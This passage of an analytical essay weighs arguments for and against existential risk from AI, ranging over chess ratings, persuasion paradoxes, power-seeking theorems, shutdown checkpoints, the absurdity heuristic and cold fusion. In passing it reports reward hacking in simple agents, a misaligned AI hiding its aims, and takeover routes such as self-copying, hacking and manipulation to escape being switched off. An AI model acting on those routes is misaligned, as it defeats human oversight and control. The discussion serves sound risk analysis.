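People who warn about superintelligence think their critics' *d* is low because a much better mind would have chosen the route to catastrophe. In *Belief in Intelligence* (2008), Yudkowsky considers a game between Garry Kasparov, the former world chess champion, and an ordinary grandmaster. Yudkowsky plays too badly to tell the two apart by their moves. To predict either player's next move, he could only guess the one that looked best to him. He still expects Kasparov to win. His belief that Kasparov plays better is about how the game will end, so he can hold it without predicting any moves.

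Chess ratings put a number on this kind of confidence. If one player's rating is *D* points above the other's, the stronger player's expected share of the points, counting a draw as half, is

1 / (1 + 10^(−*D*/400)).

In chess, an Elo lead of 400 points gives an expected score of about 0.91, and a lead of 800 gives 0.99. The formula doesn't include openings or tactics. If the weaker player studies the board and sees no way to lose, the forecast should hardly change, because they would miss most of the ways to lose.

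This is a good answer to a critic whose only objection is that nobody can name the decisive move. But the forecast relies on thousands of earlier games in which higher-rated players beat lower-rated ones, and on rules that give both sides equal forces and make it possible to win by skill. In noughts and crosses, anyone who knows the game can force a draw, however clever their opponent is. Even in chess, a strong player who starts without most of their pieces may lose to a weak one.

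So we have to ask whether greater intelligence decides outcomes in the real world, as it does in chess, or makes little difference, as in noughts and crosses. Richards, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues argue in *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk* that intelligence has not decided which species survive. Humans have driven less intelligent species to extinction, but Richards and colleagues know of no other species that has done so by being cleverer. They do know of cases of the reverse, such as the Late Devonian period, when the spread of plants changed the atmosphere and probably helped to kill off three-quarters of all species, many of which were presumably more intelligent than a plant. This is a good objection to the idea that the cleverer species always wins, but it is weaker evidence that a cleverer opponent is safe, because the plants weren't trying to do anything and the extinctions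 caused by humans are the closest example to what people fear from AI.

Nielsen distinguishes three barriers that even a superintelligence would face. Some problems may be too hard for it to think through. Others need resources. Physicists needed an enormous particle accelerator to search for the Higgs boson, however clever they were. A third group needs experiments. With a perfect theory of physics and unlimited computing power, one could perhaps deduce that DNA was possible, but not that human bodies use it, because that is an accident of evolution and somebody had to observe it. An AI trying to design a disease or predict a government's actions would quickly run into this third barrier.

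The barriers are lower where people already have accurate theories. Mathematicians needed no experiments to discover public-key cryptography, which lets strangers exchange secrets over an open line, and Nielsen expects an advanced AI to find many other things implicit in what people already know. Skill therefore matters a great deal in breaking into computers, and less in biology or building a factory. The strength of the chess analogy depends on which of these a catastrophe would require, so people who rely on it can't entirely avoid discussing how one would happen.

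### Must a warning supply a scenario?

Someone who smells smoke can warn the household without knowing how the fire started, because the smell is evidence that something is burning. A warning needs evidence, but a detailed scenario is only one kind. People disagree about how much evidence to require. *Why They Disagree* (2025), which breaks down the arguments of speakers on both sides of the AI debate into chains of reasoning, traces part of their dispute over whether precautions are premature or overdue to different standards of evidence.

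Nielsen thinks superintelligence is a serious danger, but that the arguments on both sides are not very good. He attributes this more to the nature of the problem than to the people arguing about it, and gives three reasons, which he calls persuasion paradoxes.

Nielsen's first paradox is that the most direct way to show that extinction is possible is to describe in detail how to cause it, which would itself create the danger. Convincing instructions for a cheap antimatter bomb would be a much better argument than a remark that an AI might find some, but nobody should publish them. An investor complained to Nielsen that people who predict doom never describe convincingly how things will go wrong. Nielsen sympathised, but said this vagueness was something to celebrate.

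The second is that a very strong argument that something is dangerous tends to make people prevent it. If someone around 1940 had shown convincingly that nuclear weapons would set fire to the atmosphere, governments would have been much less likely to build them. The third is that any route we can describe in detail doesn't take superhuman intelligence to devise, since we thought of it ourselves. Novelists have the same trouble writing characters cleverer than themselves.

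Nielsen says that these obstacles would exist whether the fears were justified or "total baloney". The lack of a scenario is therefore weak evidence against the danger, but it can't be evidence for it either. Someone who knew how to cause a catastrophe would refuse to publish the method, and someone with only a vague fear might also refuse to give details.

The paradoxes also leave more room for argument than they seem to. People can show a dangerous recipe to independent experts in confidence. They can also say which steps a disaster would need and how likely each is, without explaining how to carry them out. The second paradox makes a forecast hard to check afterwards, but people can still argue well for it now, as long as they say what will happen if nobody acts. And although we can't describe a superintelligence's best plan, we may be able to describe a worse one that would still work.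 If human cunning is enough to cause a disaster, greater cunning is too. Nielsen himself says the barrier to prediction isn't completely opaque, because even a superintelligence would have to obey the laws of physics.

A detailed catastrophe scenario is easier to check than a vague one, but less likely to come true. "AI might do it somehow" covers many more possibilities, but gives critics nothing to test. Suppose there are 20 independent routes to some catastrophe, each with a 0.5% chance. The chance that at least one leads to catastrophe is about 9.5%. If a critic proves that one route is impossible, the total drops only to about 9.1%. People who warn about AI can therefore fairly say that refuting one example doesn't refute their broader claim.

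But routes usually have steps in common. If all 20 require an AI to run power stations and chip factories without human help, a critic who shows that this won't happen for a century has ruled out all 20 for that long. And if the people giving the warning published the route they thought most likely, refuting it is a reason to think their unpublished routes are less likely too. It would help if they listed the steps that every route shares, because both sides could most usefully argue about those.

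### Thorstad's demand for mechanisms

A warning can also set out general premises instead of a story. *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2021) does this with six premises. The first two are that by 2070 it will be possible and affordable to build powerful AI agents, and that there will be strong incentives to build them. The third is that it will be much harder to build agents with the right aims than agents with the wrong aims that still look attractive to use. The last three are that some agents with the wrong aims will seek power over people, that this will grow until humanity has lost all its power, and that this loss will be an existential catastrophe.

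Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, objects that the argument relies on a much stronger claim than its supporters have defended. He separates three claims that they tend to treat as one. The weakest is that power is useful for many different goals. The second is that many intelligent agents will therefore pursue power. The strongest, which the argument needs, is that they will pursue so much power that humanity would permanently lose control of its future if they succeeded. Thorstad says that money would help him with many of his goals, but that he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the rule of law. Anyone arguing that AI will take over has to show that it won't have scruples like these, or that they will be too weak to stop it.

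The usual evidence for this is that AI systems learn the wrong goals. In one simulation, a system that lost points for any dry tomato plants it could see learned to put a bucket over its head. Another, trained to open chests with keys, collected keys and ignored the chests. Thorstad accepts that such mistakes happen, but says that nobody has shown they will grow into a catastrophe, and that many of the examples come from very simple systems. A language model has learned much more about what people want. He asked GPT-4o to imagine it was a superintelligence whose only aim was to cure cancer quickly, then asked whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up the research. It said no and gave sensible moral reasons.

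The GPT-4o example is the weakest part of Thorstad's case. It shows that the model can recognise what people would object to, which matters because some of the older stories assumed a machine too literal-minded to do so. But it doesn't show how a model would act when pursuing its own aim. He mentions that a system with bad aims would have a reason to hide them, and such a system would have given him the same answer. His bank example is better, since people who infer a takeover from the usefulness of power have left out everything else the agent might care about.

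Some researchers have tried to fill the gap with mathematics. In 2021 Alexander Turner and colleagues proved that, in a certain class of models, most ways of assigning rewards to outcomes favour keeping options open. Being switched off is a single outcome, while staying on leads to many, so if each outcome is equally likely to be the best, the best one will usually require staying on. In reply, Thorstad imagines Dreamland, a large network of harmless states, such as counting sheep, that an agent can enter but never leave. If Dreamland is big enough, the same counting shows that most ways of assigning rewards favour going there. So either people can make AI safe by telling it about Dreamland, or counting outcomes is a poor way to predict what an agent will do.

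He adds that the number of bad things a person could do to an old lady crossing the road has little bearing on whether they will help her. How people raise and teach an agent affects what it wants, and the theorem leaves that out. This weakens the inference from the mathematics to a prediction, but it doesn't show that training will give an AI good aims, which would take evidence about training.

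Thorstad (2025), in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, asks what an AI could do if it did want power. Earlier arguments assumed that AI would improve itself very rapidly. Thorstad thinks this improbable, and praises writers such as Carlsmith for trying to argue for the risk without that assumption. But a less powerful AI would have to rely on hacking, money, social influence and access to weapons, and someone then needs to explain how these would end humanity. He says that even people worried about existential risk increasingly agree that using every nuclear weapon in the world to kill as many people as possible would probably fall far short of ending humanity.

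It is therefore fair to ask people who use the chess analogy how the opponent would win, unless they have reason to expect one overwhelmingly superior to humans.

### Engineered pandemics and the inscrutable

Thorstad has made the same demand about pandemics, where no one can excuse missing details by appealing to a superintelligence. In his 2020 book *The Precipice*, Toby Ord put the chance of an existential catastrophe by 2100 at 1 in 10,000 from natural pandemics and 1 in 30 from engineered ones. In *Exaggerating the risks (Part 13)*, Thorstad (2023) concluded that the book's discussion of pandemics contained very little argument for these figures.

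Ord describes leaks from laboratories, but Thorstad answers that nobody thinks a disease like the 1918 influenza has a 1 in 30 chance of ending civilisation. In 2014 the American government commissioned a thousand-page study of experiments that make viruses more dangerous, and it modelled at most 80 million deaths, or about one person in a hundred. Ord also describes the Soviet biological weapons programme, which had 9,000 scientists and tons of smallpox and plague. Thorstad quotes an expert who concluded that the programme never produced a weapon that would have changed the outcome of a battle. Ord asks what will happen when members of a murderous cult can create a pandemic, and Thorstad responds that "questions are not arguments".

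Two of Thorstad's readers gave good replies. In discussing natural pandemics, he had said that no one believes 10,000 repeats of COVID-19 would include an existential catastrophe. One reader replied that he should have considered 10,000 different pandemics, some of them far deadlier. The same reader objected that what amateurs or armies can do now is a poor guide to what they could do in 2085, and that nobody can have observations from that year. Another reader accepted that the risk would probably rise, but thought past trends could still inform the estimate. This reader suggested comparing the number of laboratory accidents with the falling cost of reading DNA and extending the trend, while allowing for better vaccines and protective equipment. The reader still found the way Ord reached 1 in 30 "ad hoc and opaque".

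That seems right on the evidence Thorstad reviews. Ord gives good reasons to worry that pandemics will become more dangerous, but those reasons are about as consistent with a risk of 1 in 300 as with 1 in 30. Thorstad's own case is also less complete than he suggests. He says most experts are deeply sceptical, but the two papers he quotes here are about amateurs and terrorists, so they provide little evidence about what a government might be able to build by the end of the century.

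When he asked people who work on these risks for details, they said the details were too dangerous to share. He told Pierson and Gibert that he had asked one of these people why they didn't tell the CIA, and got no answer. Nielsen's first paradox explains a refusal to publish, but not a refusal to consult anyone. Someone who knew a real route to catastrophe would have more to show an independent reviewer, so declining even a confidential review is evidence that there isn't much to see. The evidence is mild, because people may also decline if they distrust intelligence agencies or fear giving a government ideas for a weapon.

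Thorstad sees a pattern he calls "regression to the inscrutable". As researchers study asteroids, volcanoes and nuclear war and find that none is likely to kill everyone, people who worry about extinction "place increasing confidence in the least evidentially and scientifically tractable risks". His interviewers objected that this might be reasonable, because if we can show that the familiar dangers are small, most of whatever risk remains must come from dangers we can't yet measure.

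Thorstad agrees with that much, but he rejects keeping the total the same. Suppose, with invented figures, that someone gives five familiar dangers 1% each and two mysterious ones 2.5% each, for a total of 10%. Research then cuts the familiar ones to 0.1% each. The total should fall to 5.5%, with the mysterious dangers making up about 91% of it, up from half. That larger share is fine, but it would be a mistake to keep the total at 10% by raising the mysterious dangers to a combined 9.5%, unless there were a separate reason to believe in the 10%. Thorstad compares this to proofreading 50 sentences. Finding that 49 are true shows that the last is false only if you already know that one of the 50 is false. Otherwise, it is a reason to trust the last one too.

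He also says that estimates for the mysterious dangers should fall. This is reasonable if people arrived at all seven figures in the same way, because errors in five of them would then cast doubt on the method. It is less convincing where the estimates rest on different reasons. The rarity of large asteroids, for example, is not evidence about what a laboratory could build. Thorstad also credits effective altruists, whose movement he is criticising, with showing that nuclear war would probably not kill everyone, so at least some of them lower their estimates in response to evidence.

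Dangers from AI don't have to remain mysterious, because people can search systematically for ways it could cause a catastrophe. *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, a 2025 study from RAND, an American policy research organisation, examines whether AI could cause human extinction by means that scientists already understand, including nuclear weapons, engineered diseases and deliberate changes to the climate. The researchers concluded, broadly, that this would be extremely difficult but that they could not rule it out.

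That is close to a failed search, and much better evidence than a critic dismissing the risk without investigating it. It is a reason to lower one's estimate for the routes they examined, where their *d* may have been fairly high, but it is much weaker evidence about means nobody has thought of. It would have been wrong for them to say "impossible", since they had found obstacles and not a contradiction. The study also shows that researchers can publicly discuss how extinction might happen without giving instructions for causing it.

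### Chances to intervene

Some critics can describe how an AI catastrophe would unfold but think people would stop it. Pinker wrote that the way to deal with a malevolent, all-powerful computer is "don't build one". Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, suggested in 2016 that people would notice what was happening and turn the computers off. By 2023 he was worried too, mainly about people misusing AI.

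Richards and colleagues give the fullest version of this argument. They grant that a superintelligence might exist and ask what it would need to survive without us. People supply AI with energy, chips and data centres. Before it could do without people, machines would have to run the mines, ships, power stations and chip factories, along with everything that connects them. Robotics is developing much more slowly than software, so this would take a long time, and each major step would give people a chance to see the danger growing and change course. Until then, they say, an AI would have reason to preserve us, since it would need us as much as we need oxygen-producing plants.

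Swoboda and colleagues turn this into a formal argument. A dangerous superintelligence would have to pass several checkpoints. People must decide to build it, give up control of the resources it needs, automate the economy, give it access to terrible weapons, and fail to switch it off. People can intervene at each checkpoint, so they can prevent the catastrophe.

Even if that is true, people may be able to prevent a catastrophe without being likely to. Suppose there are four checkpoints and people have a 70% chance of stopping the danger at each. If the four are independent, the danger gets past all of them about 0.8% of the time. But the same problem could weaken every checkpoint at once. If, in one case out of ten, governments are racing each other and have only a 20% chance of stopping the danger at each checkpoint, the overall chance that it gets through rises to about 4.8%, about six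 times as high. Multiple checkpoints therefore offer less protection than they seem to if they all depend on the same people being willing to slow down.

Swoboda and colleagues make a different criticism. They distinguish checkpoints before a superintelligence exists from those after, and they think the later ones are nearly worthless. A superintelligence could make money on the financial markets, manipulate public opinion, gain access to weapons by hacking, and store copies of itself in many places before anyone tried to turn it off.

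This argument is convincing about the off switch, because a very capable program would be good at copying files and breaking into computers, but it is less convincing about the economy. Money and persuasion might get people to build a chip factory, but the AI would still need people to run it, so the dependence that Richards and colleagues describe would remain until machines could do the work. Swoboda and colleagues get much of their conclusion from the definition of superintelligence as better than people at almost everything, and Thorstad would ask them for the mechanism. But an AI that needs some people doesn't need all of them, or need them to be free, so dependence is a better argument against sudden extinction than against a gradual loss of control.

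Richards and colleagues consider the possibility of an AI manipulating people into building what it needs. They recommend teaching people to recognise manipulation, much as companies train staff to spot fraudulent emails. This training would help against systems like today's, but that doesn't show it would work against a far more persuasive system.

Swoboda and colleagues find the earliest checkpoint, deciding whether to build the system at all, the most promising. It requires people to recognise that a system is dangerous before they finish it, and then to agree to stop. AI models have sometimes developed abilities that their developers did not predict, and companies that stand to profit have a motive to play down the danger. When an open letter in 2023 asked laboratories to pause developing more powerful systems for six months, none did. That was one request, made before any disaster, so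 it is weak evidence about what companies and governments would do after a serious accident. But a critic who relies on this checkpoint has to assume that they would stop before such an accident persuaded them to.

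## When a claim's absurdity is evidence against it

Many people never look for a way a catastrophe could happen because the idea strikes them as absurd. They are using the absurdity heuristic, which means treating a claim as improbable because it is very unlike what they are used to. This usually works because people's experience is a rough record of what happens, so a claim unlike anything in it is probably false. Nobody has time to investigate every claim about ghosts or perpetual-motion machines, and the entry on the *absurdity heuristic* on the web forum LessWrong calls the habit useful "epistemic hygiene".

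In his 2007 essay *Absurdity Heuristic, Absurdity Bias*, Yudkowsky suspects that absurdity provokes people most when it would ruin a plan or suggests that someone is cheating. A stranger who says he saw a little blue man in the street is odd, but he becomes a threat if he says the blue man will bring you gold in exchange for your wallet. Warnings of extinction often come with a request for money or new laws, which may be one reason people scorn them.

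### Where the heuristic misleads

Yudkowsky describes three situations in which the heuristic fails. In one, people judge by appearances although they know laws that should override them. Most things fall when you let go of them, but anyone who can calculate the forces on a helium balloon should expect it to rise. In 1913, accusers charged the radio pioneer Lee de Forest with fraud, citing his "absurd" claim that people would be able to send the human voice across the Atlantic before many years. The physics of radio was a better guide than how the claim sounded. Among existential risks, asteroids are the clearest case. A rock 10 kilometres across, arriving at 20 kilometres per second, carries about as much energy as 75 million one-megaton bombs, so it could end civilisation even though the idea sounds absurd.

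People also go wrong when they let a strange-sounding conclusion outweigh abstract evidence for it. Yudkowsky's example is a set of studies that, he says, found no net benefit from extra spending on medicine. Someone who rejects these studies only because everyone knows that medicine cures people, and not because of a flaw in their methods, is making this mistake.

In the remaining case, which matters most for AI, the heuristic fails because the regularities people are used to don't last as long as the period they are forecasting. Yudkowsky thinks the surface of life changes so much in fifty years that the future usually looks absurd from the present. His 2007 list of absurd-sounding events included thinking machines, water flowing upward and the dead coming back to life. Whether or not today's AI systems think, thinking machines already sound less strange than they did then, while the other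 two sound as strange as ever.

He doesn't conclude that anything can happen. As far as anyone knows, he says, no event of the 20th century broke the law of conservation of energy, which physicists already knew in 1850. A reader pointed out that nuclear reactions break the 1850 version, and that physicists kept the law by counting mass as a form of energy. Even so, a claim that breaks a well-tested law deserves much more suspicion than one that only clashes with everyday experience.

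How much a claim's absurdity counts against it therefore depends partly on the length of the forecast. Someone who finds it absurd that AI will take over by next spring is relying on regularities that need to hold for only a few months, but to find a takeover by 2100 equally absurd, they have to trust those regularities for most of a century. If that trust is misplaced, they lose one reason for doubt but do not gain a reason to expect a takeover.

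### Is "absurd" a worse forecast than "I don't know"?

Yudkowsky makes the stronger claim that over the last few centuries the absurdity heuristic has done worse than maximum entropy, which means spreading probability evenly over the possibilities. A claim that is either true or false would get 50%. He writes that people would have done better to say "I don't know".

One can test this with the logarithmic score, a standard way of grading forecasts. If a forecaster gave probability *p* to what actually happened, the penalty is −log₂ *p*. A forecaster who always says 50% pays a penalty of 1 every time. One who gives 1% to a claim pays only 0.014 if it turns out false, but 6.64 if it turns out true. If *f* is the share of such claims that come true, the two forecasters do equally well when

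6.64*f* + 0.014(1 − *f*) = 1,

which gives an *f* of about 15%. Calling claims absurd, in the sense of giving each of them 1%, does worse than saying "I don't know" only if more than about 15% of them come true.

| Probability given to each "absurd" claim | Penalty if it is true | Penalty if it is false | Share that must come true for 50% to do better |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 10% | 3.32 | 0.152 | 27% |
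| 1% | 6.64 | 0.014 | 15% |
| 0.1% | 9.97 | 0.001 | 10% |
| One in a million | 19.93 | almost 0 | 5% |

Nobody seems to have counted how many claims that people called absurd came true. One of Yudkowsky's readers agreed that the heuristic had failed badly on things that looked absurd a century ago and then happened, but called these a highly self-selected sample. People still remember de Forest but not the promoters whose inventions never worked. The reader doubted that the heuristic would do so badly on everything people predicted in 1900, and recalled a list of predictions from that year of which perhaps half had come roughly true. This is a memory of a single list, whose author presumably thought the predictions likely, so it is weak evidence about ideas that seemed absurd at the time.

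"I don't know" is also ambiguous. Someone who says it could mean that they divide the possible futures into a hundred and give each the same probability, 1%, which is what the scoffer gave. If "I don't know" means this, Yudkowsky's comparison is much less favourable to ignorance.

Another reader worked out a weaker version of his point that holds. Suppose 10 in 100 "absurd" claims come true. A forecaster who gave each of them 1% gets a total penalty of about 68, which is better than the 100 for one who gave each 50%. But a forecaster who gave each 10% would have a penalty of only 47. So the strangeness of a claim can be a good reason to doubt it, but not a good enough reason to give it 1%. The reader who had recalled the list from 1900 thought the word "absurd" confuses people because it can describe either how a claim sounds or how improbable it is, and that for events decades away, how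 a claim sounds doesn't justify calling it improbable.

### When to stop investigating

Scott Alexander made fun of Neom, a Saudi project that included a skyscraper as tall as One World Trade Center and as long as Ireland. A reader objected that Alexander himself believes things other people find absurd, including that AI is dangerous. He replied in *Absurdity Bias, Neom Edition* that every argument depends at some point on a judgement of absurdity.

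Suppose he had calculated that the building would cost ten times its budget. He would still have had to assume that the Saudis can't build ten times more cheaply than anyone else. He could check that against their other projects, but then he would have to assume that they weren't hiding a far better construction technology. Nobody can question every assumption, so at some point people have to trust their intuition.

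Alexander thinks a writer can reasonably stop arguing once readers agree that the alternative is absurd. He could stop immediately with Neom, because almost nobody he knew thought it was a good idea. It is different when there are people on both sides. As a young man, he looked for responses to a book of supposedly scientific studies of extrasensory perception and found only sceptics calling its believers morons, which didn't help him judge the studies. By this standard, calling AI risk absurd isn't enough in a public debate, because many people in the audience don't find it absurd.

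Knowing when to stop is harder when you are thinking alone, and Alexander calls his own advice on this mediocre. He suggests making predictions and keeping score. If things you give a 1% chance happen a third of the time, you are dismissing ideas too soon. He also recommends reconsidering when someone you trust asks you to, and occasionally checking something you are sure of.

Alexander also suggests asking why the idea came up at all. If you pick a number between one and a million and wonder whether a random draw will match it, you can dismiss the possibility, because you chose the number on a whim. Neom came up because a government was prepared to spend $500 billion on it, so anyone who calls it absurd has to explain why a government would do that. Alexander's explanation was that the king was a megalomaniac and his subjects were afraid to contradict him. He admitted that this is much the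 same as Bulverism, which he hates. It is more defensible here than in Lewis's story, because Alexander was deciding whether the government's confidence was evidence, and that depends partly on its motives.

### The argument that AI risk is ridiculous

In 2023 a LessWrong post, *Formalizing the “AI x-risk is unlikely because it is ridiculous” argument*, tried to set out the reasoning behind this gut reaction ("x-risk" means existential risk). Its author finds the case for AI risk at least as strong, but thinks the reaction deserves serious study. The author also thinks people arrive at very low estimates only through this reaction. That is wrong about at least some people, such as the sceptics in the adversarial collaboration, who had studied the arguments closely and gave detailed reasons.

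The post imagines a sceptic called Bob and a worrier called Alice. Bob begins by noting that the value of what people consume has grown along a regular curve for 12,000 years, despite many disasters. Extinction would end that growth, so Bob thinks extinction is unlikely.

The curve is less reassuring than it looks. The post's graph shows growth as a straight line only because of an unusual scale that ends in 2047. A curve of that kind has the form

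*Y* = *C* / (2047 − *t*)^*k*,

where *Y* is output, *t* is the year, and *C* and *k* are constants. If *k* is 1, output doubles whenever the time remaining halves, so it doubles between 2027 and 2037 and again by 2042. In 2047 it becomes infinite, and after that the formula means nothing. One reader said that Bob should therefore expect something unprecedented within 30 years. Another noted that the curve measures things made on purpose, which machines could go on making after people had gone.

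Other readers proposed a different reference class, the set of past cases used to estimate the probability of a new one. Past civilisations have collapsed, and nearly all species have died out, including every other human species. The post's author replied that, judging by these examples, humanity would still have a thousand years left, or perhaps a million. Bob's trend is some evidence that ordinary setbacks won't stop growth, but it covers only disasters that people survived.

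Bob's next reason is that clever arguments often fail in ways nobody foresaw. One commenter's example was the Marxist case that capitalism would collapse, which may have seemed strong at the time, though another reader had always found it vague. To allow for this, Bob needs to say how likely Alice's argument is to be right, and also how likely a catastrophe is if she is wrong. If *r* is the chance that the argument is right, *a* the risk if it is and *b* the risk if it isn't, the total risk is

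*ra* + (1 − *r*)*b*.

The post's author gave Yudkowsky's model of AI a 20% chance of being right, and put the risk of catastrophe at about 99% if it is. He added a 40% chance that the model is wrong and a catastrophe happens anyway, for a total of about 60%. If that 40% had been 1%, the total would still have been about 21%. Bob can get below 1% only if he gives the argument less than about a 1% chance of being right, and the fact that clever arguments often fail doesn't justify going that low.

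A discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum, *We should expect to worry more about speculative risks*, includes a similar calculation. Suppose you expect that investigating 100 speculative dangers would lower your estimate to 1% for 99 of them and raise it to 100% for the other. Before you investigate, your estimate for each should be about 2%. The commenter who worked this out said it takes more than "hmm, maybe" to justify 10%, though learning that many people had studied the danger and were still worried could be enough. Another reader replied that the answer depends on the assumptions. If one danger in ten turned out to be certain, the estimate would be about 11%.

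### Ideas that come from science fiction

Bob also distrusts ideas that he first met in science fiction. A bad idea usually disappears before he hears of it, unless a good film makes it famous, so among the ideas he has heard of, those from fiction are worse on average. The post grants that stories have anticipated many real inventions, but this doesn't show how often ideas in stories come true.

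In an invented example, 100 of 1,000 ideas about the future are true. Fiction writers use 200 of the ideas without regard to truth, so 20 of those are true. Bob hears about all 200, but he hears about the other 800 only if experts accept them. The experts accept all 80 of the true ones and a tenth of the 720 false ones, or 72. An idea he hears only from experts therefore has a 53% chance of being true (80 in 152), compared with 10% for one he knows only from fiction.

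But 10% is also the chance that an idea is true before anyone has written about it or examined it. Appearing in fiction leaves that chance unchanged, because fiction doesn't screen out bad ideas. If experts accept the ideas from fiction at the same rates, they accept 20 true ones and 18 false ones. An idea that has appeared in fiction and been accepted by experts is then 53% likely to be true, the same as an accepted idea with no film behind it. Bob should therefore ignore the film and ask whether anyone has tested the idea independently. If the experts became worried because they grew up on the same films, their agreement is weaker evidence.

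One reader objected that fiction writers may choose ideas because they look cool, which might have nothing to do with whether they come true. The example assumes this, and fiction still matters in it because of what Bob doesn't hear. He also observed that stories influence what people try to build, and that some attempts succeed, as with tablet computers, while others fail, as with jetpacks. He thought stories about AI mostly borrow from human history, with machines as the oppressed or the oppressors. That makes the machines too human, but the stories may still capture something about power and conflict that doesn't depend on human nature.

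### The persuader's interests

Alice benefits if Bob believes her, whether or not the danger is real. If it isn't, she may still win donations and standing, and if it is, his help makes her own death less likely. She would make her case either way, so the fact that she is making it is almost no evidence for or against the danger. The post adds that if Alice is a skilled arguer and her best case still leaves Bob unsatisfied, that may count against her claim. This is reasonable if Bob is a good judge of such arguments, since she would probably have a better case if the danger were real.

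The most common reply to the post was that these reasons can help someone decide whether to look into AI risk, but that examining the arguments should then largely replace them. Statisticians say that one piece of information "screens off" another if the second adds nothing once you have the first, as the cook's reputation adds nothing to your judgment of a soup you have already tasted. Someone who has examined the case for AI risk should be able to identify a false assumption or a step that doesn't follow, and should become more worried if they can't.

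How much weight first impressions deserve after a careful reading depends on how well the reader can check the argument. Suppose Bob's first impressions give Alice's argument a 2% chance of being sound. If he would catch a flaw in an unsound argument 80% of the time, and he finds none, the chance rises to about 9%. If he would catch it 99% of the time, the chance rises to about 67%. An expert who has read the argument carefully can therefore mostly set first impressions aside, but a layperson who can't follow the technical steps is right to keep giving them some weight.

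### Other people's ridicule

People who can't judge an argument for themselves often rely on how others react to it. Ridicule is a kind of testimony, and its value depends on whether the scoffers have relevant expertise, know the argument, and reached their opinions independently. Building AI systems teaches an engineer what they can do today, but not whether a government would shut one down in time, which is a political question. Most respondents in Field's survey knew little or nothing about instrumental convergence, so many AI researchers who ridicule the risk may be thinking of the version shown in films.

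Independence matters as much for ridicule as for failed searches. If one expert's ridicule halves the odds that a warning is true, ten experts who judged it independently would cut the odds by a factor of about a thousand, but ten who were repeating the same colleague would only halve them.

A source's reputation can make a claim seem more or less likely than it is. The philosopher of science Huw Price (2022), in *Risk and Scientific Reputation*, describes a bet he made with a physicist in 2011 about two unlikely claims from Italy. A respected team had reported particles travelling faster than light. An engineer named Andrea Rossi said he had a working reactor based on cold fusion, the supposed fusion of atomic nuclei near room temperature. The physicist thought the particles were the better bet because of who had reported them. Price preferred Rossi's claim because it broke no fundamental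 law, since the nuclei certainly contain the energy. The faster-than-light measurement turned out to be caused by a badly fastened optical cable. Price later conceded that Rossi had not produced convincing evidence either, and that Rossi's business dealings showed signs of dishonesty.

Ridicule also spreads more easily than knowledge. Later in *Risk and Scientific Reputation*, Price discusses words such as "crank" and "pseudoscience", which he calls epistemic slurs. They express contempt as well as disagreement, and people who couldn't take part in the scientific debate can easily repeat them. A thousand people may therefore use such a word on the basis of only a handful of informed opinions.

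### Reputation traps

In March 1989 the chemists Martin Fleischmann and Stanley Pons announced at a press conference in Utah that they had achieved fusion on a table top. Their apparatus passed a current through heavy water, which contains a heavier form of hydrogen, using a palladium electrode. They said it gave off more heat than chemistry could explain. Many laboratories tried to reproduce the result and most failed. Within months the idea was being ridiculed. *Gatekeeping* (Messinger, Metzler and Price 2026), a history some of whose authors work in the field, quotes an editor at *Nature* who wondered in 1990 whether "unrestrained mockery" would have ended the idea sooner. The editor's models of scientific confidence were Lord Kelvin on the age of the Sun and Rutherford on atomic energy, both of whom were wrong.

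Price calls what followed a reputation trap. Scientists who take a ridiculed subject seriously risk being ridiculed themselves, so most avoid it. Those who do study it have already lost their standing, and others ignore their results. The reasoning then becomes circular. People dismiss new experiments because they know from the failed experiments of 1989 that cold fusion is pseudoscience.

In a trap like this, experts' silence is weaker evidence against a claim than it normally would be. Suppose, with invented figures, that the chance of a respected laboratory confirming the claim within ten years is 80% if the claim is true and 5%, by mistake, if it is false. Ten years without a confirmation would then multiply the odds that the claim is true by 0.20/0.95, or about 0.21. If fear of ridicule cuts the two chances to 10% and 1%, the same silence multiplies the odds by 0.90/0.99, or about 0.91,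 which barely changes them.

The trap can also make the research caught in it worse. The physicist David Goodstein, whom Messinger and colleagues quote at length, had friends on both sides of the dispute. He wrote in 1994 that cold fusion papers hardly ever appeared in refereed journals and so missed the usual scrutiny. He added that the researchers avoided criticising one another for fear of helping their enemies, and that in these conditions "crackpots flourish". An outsider would then find plenty to laugh at, even if some of the research was sound.

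All this weakens one argument against cold fusion, but it isn't evidence that cold fusion is real. Every crank can say that fear of ridicule keeps scientists away, so it helps to look at what people with money and good reputations found when they did investigate. In 2004 the US Department of Energy asked 18 reviewers to assess a paper by proponents. A third were at least somewhat convinced that there was evidence of nuclear reactions. The other two-thirds were not, though that is far from the consensus that a word like "pseudoscience" implies. From 2015 Google paid for an investigation by about 30 researchers. They reported in *Nature* in 2019 that they had found no evidence of the effect, though they had struggled to create the conditions in which it was supposed to occur.

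Messinger and colleagues object that Google's teams, like those of 1989, could not truly repeat the original experiments because nobody had fully described them. The objection is fair, but it also makes the claim very hard to refute. The Energy Department's panel had already complained in 1989 that believers could discount any failed experiment by saying it hadn't worked for unknown reasons.

Not all the critics relied on ridicule. *Cold fusion back in the spotlight (courtesy of Templeton)* (2015), a blogger's reply to one of Price's essays, deferred to the scientific consensus but also argued on physical grounds that fusion should produce gamma rays, which nobody had detected. Messinger and colleagues say there are dozens of reports of unexplained radiation, including gamma rays, but concede that the observations have tended to be sporadic, poorly measured or impossible to repeat. An argument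 like the blogger's would give a critic grounds for doubt even if nobody had ever mocked the subject.

Price's own forecasts have not held up well. He bet several sceptics, at long odds, that Rossi or a company called Brillouin Energy would produce fairly convincing evidence within three years. In 2019 three physicists judged that neither had. By 2022 he was at least 80% confident that a Japanese company, Clean Planet, was producing unexplained heat, and the Japanese press had reported plans to sell boilers based on its technology in 2023. In January 2026 he and his co-authors were still waiting for someone to release a working prototype. An American government agency has put about $10 million into eight projects, hoping for a single experiment that any laboratory can repeat, which would do more to settle the matter than any change in the field's reputation.

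### How much doubt justifies ignoring a danger

Price's main argument is that cold fusion's critics were reckless even if they were right, because they ignored how bad it would be to be wrong. He takes the idea of weighing the consequences of error from the philosopher Heather Douglas, who points out that emergency rooms accept many false alarms to avoid missing a heart attack, while courts try above all not to convict the innocent. The worse a possible failure, the less likely it has to be before we can safely ignore it. In *Big bang, low bar*, Price (2024) complains that even well-qualified people have overlooked this when discussing existential risk from AI.

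The principle is about when to investigate, and it doesn't make any claim more probable. Investigating is worthwhile if

*p* × *d* × *B* > *c*,

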